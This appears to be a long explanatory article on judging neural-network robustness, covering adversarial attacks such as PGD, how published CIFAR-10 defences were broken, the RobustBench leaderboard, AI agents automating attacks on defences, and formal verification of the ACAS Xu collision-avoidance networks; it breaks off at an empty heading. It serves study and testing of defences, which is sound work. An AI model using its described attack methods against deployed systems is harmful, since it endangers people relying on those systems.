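# Judging Whether a Trained Neural Network Is Robust, and Whether to Deploy It When Nobody Can Be Sure

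## What robustness means and what can count as evidence of it

A deep network is a program with many layers of simple units, whose numerical settings come from fitting the program to data rather than from a programmer. Deep networks label photographs, read medical scans, steer cars and run chatbots. Robustness is how well a network keeps working when its inputs differ, by accident or by design, from the ones its makers trained and tested it on. A network that scored highly on every test its makers ran can still begin to fail when a photograph is foggy, a hospital buys a different scanner, or someone deliberately alters the input. No single test measures robustness, so anyone deciding whether to release a network usually has to judge its robustness from incomplete evidence, and withholding the network often means losing a real benefit.

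### From fitted numbers to a test score

A network that sorts photographs into classes such as "car" and "dog" receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Every unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own settings, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The settings start out random, so the answers are worthless at first. Training runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and changes every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These steps are repeated until most of the answers are right.

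Developers normally set aside some of their labelled data before training and test the network on it afterwards. This is called a held-out test, and the share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets right is its clean accuracy. Because the network was not trained on these inputs, a good score shows that it has not merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out data came from the same source as the training data (for example, the same cameras and hospitals in the same year), so the score only estimates how often the network is right on further data from that source.

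Testing is needed because a neural network is much harder to check by reading than hand-written software, where an engineer can find the line that handles, say, a missing value and reason about what it does. A network has millions of numbers or more. Most answers depend on a great many of them at once, and hardly any of them corresponds to a rule that a person could state. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to nonlinearity, nonconvexity and limited interpretability. Nonlinearity means that doubling a change to the input may not double its effect, so good behaviour at two nearby inputs does not guarantee good behaviour between them. Nonconvexity means that a search for the worst input can get stuck at a bad input and miss a worse one.

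CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an introductory brief that aircraft and car makers can use control theory to validate that complicated systems are extremely unlikely to fail, but that modern machine learning has no comparable guarantees.

### Shift, corruption and attack

Inputs can depart from the training data in several ways, and a network that copes with one may not cope with another.

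Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as different road signs in a new city or older patients at a new clinic. Random corruption instead degrades individual inputs, through sensor noise in dim light, motion blur, fog or heavy file compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a standard test of this kind of robustness by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large public image collection. In a deliberate attack, someone looks for the change that does the most harm. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong.

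Standards do not always separate these kinds of robustness. A German standard that Wang and colleagues discuss groups shift and corruption under "corruption robustness", which it treats as a matter of safety, and treats robustness to attack as a matter of security. An international standard on the quality of AI systems is broader, defining robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". That is a reasonable aspiration, but it cannot be tested because nobody can list all the circumstances.

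A usable claim of robustness names the system, the kind and size of the change, the behaviour the system must keep, and the pass mark. For example, it might state that a particular classifier keeps at least a given accuracy when its images carry random noise of a given strength. Passing that test would be little evidence that the classifier can handle fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which networks retrained on one kind of blur failed to generalise to other kinds.

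A network with a better held-out score is not necessarily more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich begin their comparison with AlexNet, which had an error rate of 43.5% on clean images. The later ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%. It also made fewer errors on corrupted images, but mostly because it was more accurate on clean images to begin with. They found that the amount of accuracy lost to corruption changed negligibly from the older family of networks to the newer one.

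### The same answer for every nearby input

For small changes to an input there is an exact definition. A network F is locally robust at an input x, for a perturbation budget ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars measure the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest change the test allows. For images, researchers most often measure distance as the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 4/255, no value may move by more than 4 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Other measures are possible. For example, a test could require that a picture of a car keep its label under any rotation of up to five degrees.

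The definition asks for the *same* answer and not for the right one. A network that answers "car" to everything satisfies it perfectly. And no useful network can satisfy it everywhere, because wherever the territory of "car" borders on the territory of "truck", some inputs lie right beside the border. So researchers take a finite test set, require correct answers as well as stable ones, and count. With N test images xᵢ and true labels yᵢ,

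robust accuracy = (number of images i with F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / N.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, their paper on faster robustness testing. Clean accuracy is the special case in which δ is zero, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case claim. One bad δ among all the permitted ones, and the image counts as lost. Corruption robustness in the sense of Hendrycks and Dietterich is an average-case claim:

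average over corruptions c of P( F(c(x)) = y ).

Average-case robustness is how often the network is right on a randomly chosen image with a randomly chosen corruption. A tester can estimate it by trying a few hundred or a few thousand such cases and taking the mean. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against attack, explain that the worst case can't be estimated this way. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

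No one can test a network on every permitted image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value may change by up to 4 whole steps in either direction, it has up to nine possible settings, and the number of permitted images can have more than 140,000 digits.

Which claim matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs. An attacker picks the image that the network handles worst, while fog affects images regardless of how well the network handles them. Carlini and colleagues argue that the worst case is worth studying even where nobody has a motive to attack, because if a capable adversary who tries hard cannot make the system misbehave, chance events probably will not either. The converse does not hold, because an adversarial example proves that a failure exists but does not show how often ordinary use would produce it, if at all.

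Carlini and colleagues also concede that real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes in pixel values. The small budget therefore represents real threats poorly, and robustness within it does not imply robustness outside it. They reply that a network that fails this easy test will almost certainly fail harder ones. That seems right, and it makes the small-budget test much better at showing that a network is not robust than at showing that it is.

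### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about robustness comes from attacks, proofs, sampling and trials in real use. Some of these give upper bounds on how robust a network is and others give lower bounds, and much confusion comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for another.

An attack is a search, by computer or by hand, for an input within the budget that makes the network fail. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust on that input. For example, if a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds changes that make it fail on 400 of those, its robust accuracy on the test set is at most 50%. A stronger attack could lower this bound but not raise it.

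A failed attack shows much less, since a stronger one might have succeeded. Doldo and colleagues report that a standard attack typically fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier within three steps, while on some other images the same method needs thousands of steps to find the harmful change. A tester who stopped after a hundred steps would have counted those images as safe. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a sensible check, which is to run the same attack on a modified version of the network that is vulnerable by construction. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original is no evidence of robustness. Even an attack that passes this check can miss harmful changes. Carlini and colleagues call robustness to attack a "negative goal", because anyone who claims it has to show that *no* attack works.

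Verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated region, including inputs that no one tested. If a verifier proves that 300 of the 1,000 images keep their correct label throughout the budget, robust accuracy is at least 30%. The attack showed that it is at most 50%, so the true figure is between 30% and 50%. The 200 images that have been neither broken by the attack nor proved safe are undecided. This gap can be wide for large networks, because exact verification generally takes more computation than is practical.

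A proof covers only the property in its statement. A proof for changes of up to 4 steps per colour value guarantees nothing at 5 steps, and nothing about fog or a new hospital. It also covers only the mathematics, and the software that carries it out may have bugs, so Doldo and colleagues hold that even provably robust networks need ordinary testing.

Sampling means drawing inputs, running them and counting the failures. The held-out test and the corruption benchmark are both samples. Statistics gives a range for the true failure rate, with an upper and a lower end, which neither an attack nor a proof provides. But the range holds only for the conditions that the sample came from. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs, yet their benchmark score is a plain average over 15 corruptions, so frosted glass counts as much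 as daylight. The list also omits dust, which a camera in a desert town will encounter. Detecting very rare failures also requires enormous samples, which is a serious obstacle for driverless cars.

A trial in real use tests the network on real inputs, including those nobody thought to script, so testers don't have to guess the conditions. But six months of success in one city shows only that the network worked there during that time, with that traffic, weather and software version. Finding out which answers were wrong can also be slow or impossible in live use.

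None of the four is enough on its own for a decision on release, so organisations combine them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operating conditions are the situations in which a system is allowed to run, such as certain roads, weather or patients. A fallback is the person or older system that takes over when the network should not be trusted. The last two help when evidence is limited. Narrowing the operating conditions reduces the claim to one the evidence can support, and a fallback limits the damage in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

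### What practitioners say and do

Engineers who run these systems seem to have learned much of this through hard experience. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who worked on self-driving cars, banking, advertising, chatbots and other products. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, so the findings are now historical. The title paraphrases an engineer at a large cloud-computing company, who admitted to having no good idea how a model would behave in production (live use) until it was there.

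The engineers responded by making live use part of the test. Ten of the 18 described staged deployment, in which a model is released in steps and each step must yield acceptable results before the next. Ten described adding cases that had failed in live use to their test data, so the held-out test kept changing. Five kept older or simpler models as fallbacks. Even so, the engineers often knew little about how their models performed in live use. One in finance had "no idea" how well the models did on live data, because feedback came at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all. Another, who worked on recommender systems, typically ignored most automatic alerts and estimated that 90% of them were not urgent.

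Shankar and colleagues recruited interviewees through the professional networks of the team's faculty members, and later also through open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter. Twelve of the 18 interviewees worked in the western United States. The counts record who brought up a practice in an open-ended conversation, so they don't show how common the practice was, even among these 18. The interviewers did not probe interviewees about risk, and did not interview product managers or other colleagues who share in the release decision.

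A larger study, from October 2026, has different weaknesses. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) asked 128 practitioners and researchers to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. In their usage, an audit goes beyond a test because the auditor judges whether the available evidence supports a stated claim. Of the respondents, 73 (57%) had taken part in robustness testing, the most common kind of robustness work reported. Only 29 (23%) had monitored robustness after deployment, although 81% agreed that continuous, automated monitoring should be a requirement.

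The gap between 81% and 23% may partly reflect the respondents' youth and inexperience rather than negligence. More than half were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, so many may never have been responsible for a live system.

The 57% figure probably overstates how common robustness testing experience is in the profession, because of how Owotogbe and colleagues recruited respondents. They picked out 1,720 people on LinkedIn and GitHub, where they searched for terms such as "AI robustness" and "adversarial robustness", and invited all of them, with a draw for a €100 gift card. Someone whose public code turns up in such a search is more likely than the average engineer to have tested for robustness. The researchers received 143 replies, discarded 15 as inconsistent, random or meaningless, and say that the sample is not statistically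 representative. The percentages also describe people's experience rather than companies' practice. A respondent who once ran a robustness test as a student counts the same as one who runs them every week for a hospital, and the survey doesn't measure what share of the networks now in use has had any robustness test.

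## Image classifiers that passed their tests and failed stronger attacks

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of them and test on the 10,000 held out. Classifying such small images has little practical use, but experiments on them take little compute. For about a decade, researchers have built CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand attack and others have tried to break them, producing an unusually long record of robustness claims, many of which proved false under stronger attacks.

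### How an attack finds a harmful change

Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect its error. An attacker can instead hold the settings fixed and calculate the gradient for the image. The gradient then shows whether slightly raising each colour value would make the network's answer better or worse.

The best-known attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update formula, which amounts to

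xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y is its true label and θ stands for the network's settings. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's scores are, and ∇ₓL is its gradient. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount α, in whichever direction raises the loss. Π is the projection. It takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image and moves it back to the nearest permitted value. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it.)

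Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and one colour value in the original photograph is 100. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 103 for this value. If raising the value increases the loss, the first step moves it to 105, the second to 107 and the third to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack changes all 3,072 colour values at once and recalculates the gradient after every step, because the best direction changes as the image changes.

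Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search gets stuck far short of the worst image by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

PGD is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs access to the network's settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the answers.

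### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training uses the attack to build a more robust network. Ordinary training looks for settings that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for settings that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker looks for the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions.

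PGD does not always find the true maximum, so even a very small loss does not guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on its training images. Still, the method has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and stronger attacks in later years have lowered that figure by only about two points. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger. A boundary between "cat" and "dog" that puts every permitted version of every image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the original images.

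### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Most rival defences did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attack but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences seemed robust only because standard attacks could not get a useful gradient from them. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their results stood.

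Thermometer encoding is one defence that hides the gradient. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined even though the network is as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%. The encoding's designers had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

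Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was misleading for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up each image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient became unusable. The same researchers treated the clean-up as if it left the image unchanged, but only when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

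The original results sometimes contained a clue. Adversarial examples made on a different network had reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to a network can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the direct attack must have been failing for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues listed this as one of five warning signs. Another is that an attack fails to reach 100% success even when it can change the image without limit. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake, because the signs do not cover every case.

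By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a new defence tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them using only well-known techniques. They chose the defences before they knew the results, but they chose them to illustrate different strategies, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.

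Some of the original attacks had stopped too early. The original tests used only ten steps of PGD against one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, and 20 to 40 steps against another, k-Winners-Take-All. Each layer in k-Winners-Take-All keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept and make the scores jump. More steps alone did not overcome these jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and the network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

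Other attacks were called adaptive but did not fit the defence. One defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how the network's scores changed. Its designers had adapted PGD to cope with the noise, but PGD still pushed the network towards extreme confidence in a wrong answer, which the detector was sensitive to. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught none of these images, although its designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

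A defence based on error-correcting codes appeared robust because its software took logarithms of exponentials in a way that produced large rounding errors, which ruined the gradient. Here too there was a clue, because the designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy. A repaired attack at the usual budget reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%.

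Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defences, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply. The designers were competent researchers who published their code or shared it on request. Their original tests seem to have been too weak because inventors usually tested their own defences and had little reason to keep improving an attack that failed.

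### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss based on differences between the class scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It needs no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack remains the usual tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

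The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare networks. In April 2026, its main CIFAR-10 list had 98 defended networks and one ordinary network. The standard budget is ε = 8/255, though a few entries, including k-Winners-Take-All, use 7.9/255. If someone finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a particular network, the leaderboard also records that result and ranks the network by the lower score.

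| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Top entry with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

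The ordinary network is right on almost 95% of unaltered images, and AutoAttack fools it on every one of them. The top entry is about one point less accurate on unaltered images, but it is still right on 73.71% under attack. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can still overturn about one in five of its correct answers with changes that a person would barely notice.

In the second row, MeanSparse added an operation to the top network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. This raised the AutoAttack score by 1.57 points, but an attack fitted to the operation brought it down to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. Similarly, the neural ODE entry added a new component to a network whose robust accuracy was 66.56%, and AutoAttack gave the combination 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the original network then reduced the combination's score to 64.20%,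 which is also below where the original started.

The k-Winners-Take-All entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40% mainly through many restarts of Square Attack. (This is a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.)

Only four of the 98 scores fell by more than one point under an attack other than AutoAttack, and all four belong to networks with an unusual component. For most entries, the two robust-accuracy columns are identical. Identical scores are mildly reassuring for plain adversarially trained networks, which people have attacked for years, but for a less familiar design they may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to break it. One small network has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 points, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

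The top entry dates from 2024. A paper from June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), still gave it as number one.

### Testing the attacks

Since a weak attack makes a network look robust, the attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a project that ran 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same computation limit for each attack. An attack's "optimality" score measures how close it comes to the smallest harmful change that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack that always matches the smallest change scores 100%, and one that needs larger changes scores less.

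The most worrying result concerns the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. On CIFAR-10, this attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A company that used the lower-scoring library could run a respected attack, see it fail, and conclude in good faith that its network was robust.

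AutoAttack also gives no indication of how close it has come to the worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues tried to provide one in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They assembled a pool of attacks that look for the smallest harmful change, then used a program to select the combination that came closest to the whole pool's best result for a given amount of computation. They built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

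At the usual CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets for changes to each colour value, AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points on average. When the limit applied instead to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average under the new combinations than under AutoAttack. Differences this small would change few decisions, and they suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient-based attacks can achieve on these networks. But every attack in the new pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that the method cannot faithfully evaluate a network that hides its gradient, the same problem that caused most of the defences to fail in 2018.

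### Handing the attack to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning by hand. Two of them later helped test whether language models could do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave AI agents a set of published defences to break. Between them, the agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of defences in original code (30% against 13%).

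An earlier version of the study, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) released that March, gives more of the detail. There were 24 exercises and 51 original implementations. An agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to produce altered images that cut the network's accuracy to less than half its clean value. The researchers divided the job into four stages:

1. get the defended network to run on an image;
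2. make it yield a gradient;
3. try an attack of one step;
4. extend that to many steps.

The best agent in this version completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. So most failures came before the attack itself had started. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Human testers also have trouble getting defence code to run. The researchers spent a few hours on each of 211 defence papers with public code, and could get the code for only 46 to run.

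A break in this benchmark doesn't prove that a defence fails, since the researchers may have run a simplified or badly tuned version of it. The scores are from 2025, and coding agents have since become much better at the kind of software work that stopped the ones tested, so today's agents would probably score above 37%. Most attacks in the March version cost between 50 cents and four dollars per defence, so a developer has little excuse for publishing a defence without first letting an agent try to break it, though an agent's failure would prove as little as any other failed attack.

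### What robustness costs in accuracy and computing

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. According to one theoretical argument, some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart using one strong clue and 10,000 faint ones. The strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot alter it. Each faint clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. A single faint clue is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the attacker can shift each number by 0.06 toward the wrong class. This swaps the two classes' averages, so a classifier that relies on the faint clues is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that ignores them is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, but is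 almost five points less accurate on clean images than one that uses them. More training data would not close that gap, because the faint clues are informative.

Photographs may not resemble this example. People recognise them accurately and are hardly affected when pixel values change by 8 steps in 255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust ought to be possible.

The leaderboard offers some support for the optimistic view. In one study, WideResNet-70-16 reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy with the standard training images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with additional ones. Size helps too, since a smaller network from the team behind the top entry, trained with the same number of synthetic images, scored lower on both measures, at 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. The two figures could not both have risen if these networks had already reached a fixed limit on combining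 the two kinds of accuracy.

However, the one-point gap on the leaderboard between the top entry and the ordinary network understates how much accuracy robust networks still lose, because that ordinary network is smaller and far from the best of its kind. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust networks with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which is right 99.5% of the time. The ten most robust networks trailed it by 5.85 points on average. The top entry gets 6.32% of unaltered images wrong, more than 12 times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

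Part of this gap comes from differences in design rather than adversarial training. So Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, and found an average gap of 7.59 points across all the CIFAR-10 entries in the main list. This average includes many older and weaker networks, and for more than half of them Bunzel had to use a related design. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, the ten most robust networks trailed the best ordinary one by 13 points.

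A developer can also choose a compromise between clean and robust accuracy. One leaderboard entry blends the answers of an ordinary and a robust network, and gets 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the top entry's on ordinary images and 4 points lower under attack.

Each step of PGD takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so adversarial training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training of the same network. Robustness also requires a larger network, which makes the relative increase in computation "even more extreme", according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The top entry also used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 for every photograph in the original training set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and still credits adversarial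 training with holding up against attack, but lists poor scaling to larger models among the method's main weaknesses.

### One score at one budget

Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 measures only the share of images that survive at that budget. If two networks both score 70%, the surviving images might all fail at 9/255 in one network and survive up to 20/255 in the other. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues object to the single score for this reason, and also because someone must choose ε before anyone knows what size of change matters. They propose finding the largest safe change for each image and reporting the distribution. They could do this with proofs for small networks that classify handwritten digits, and they found that some images were fragile in one network and much sturdier in another. For many CIFAR-10 networks, the proofs took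 too much computing to give dependable results.

Attacks can estimate the same distribution with less computation. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, the overall size of the permitted change, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Defenders of the standard test can answer that a fixed budget makes a claim precise enough to refute. Athalye and colleagues attacked every defence under the conditions its designers had chosen, so nobody could object that the attackers had changed those conditions. A shared budget also lets researchers compare networks built years apart. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to small changes a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant networks.

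This is a good defence of the leaderboard as a research tool, but a weaker reason to rely on the score when releasing a product, because real attackers choose what kind of change to make. Scionis and colleagues tested one network that kept about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no colour value could change by more than 8/255, which was one of the three best results in their collection. Its accuracy fell to 7.8% when they instead limited the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels drastically and leave the rest alone.

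## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, it advises the drone to turn or to carry on. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for an aircraft's computers. Researchers then trained an experimental set of small deep networks to reproduce the table using a fraction of the memory.

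These networks became the standard test case for verification. Their inputs have clear physical meanings, so engineers can specify the correct advice for a whole class of encounters. The networks are also small enough for a computer to prove whether they always give that advice.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, the direction it is flying, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 units in six layers and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their separation in altitude (nine steps). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues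 (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each network has about 13,000 settings. The whole set therefore has roughly 600,000 and fits into a few megabytes.

A held-out test could show that the networks usually agree with the table, but not what they advise in encounters that nobody tried. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have, and built a program called Reluplex to look for proofs. Two of the properties are, in plain words:

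- If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the advice must not be "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score of the five.

The head-on property covers every distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and every direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with similar ranges for the other three inputs. It therefore applies to every encounter within those ranges, whereas each robustness test on photographs covered only a small box around one test image.

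### From loose bounds to a proof

A toy network with two inputs shows how such a proof works. Let a and b be any numbers between 0 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The ACAS Xu units apply ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, layer by layer. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for ReLU(b − a). Adding the two highest values gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although they can't both be large at once.

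Splitting on whether a is at least b restores the connection. If a is at least b, the second unit outputs zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first unit outputs zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 and the property holds.

The best current tools begin with something better than intervals. They bound each unit by a straight line, so that the inputs stay in the formula. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

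y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1,

because a and b cancel. This proves the property without any splitting. In deeper networks the errors of many such lines add up, and the tools still have to split. They typically attack the network first, in the hope of a quick counterexample. If that fails they compute bounds, split the cases that remain undecided, and compute tighter bounds for each part. A tool that continues until every case is proved or refuted is called complete. An incomplete tool stops earlier and may answer "unknown".

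### Why splitting can take forever

Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many units are always on or always off within the region, and good bounds settle large groups of cases at once, but this is not guaranteed for every network.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast general method of finding one would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designer turned logic puzzles into networks. The solver of a puzzle must turn up to 100 switches on or off so that every condition on a list holds. Each switch became an input to the network. Half of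 the network checks the conditions, and the other half detects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that produces a particular output is then the same as solving the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly.

### From two days to two minutes

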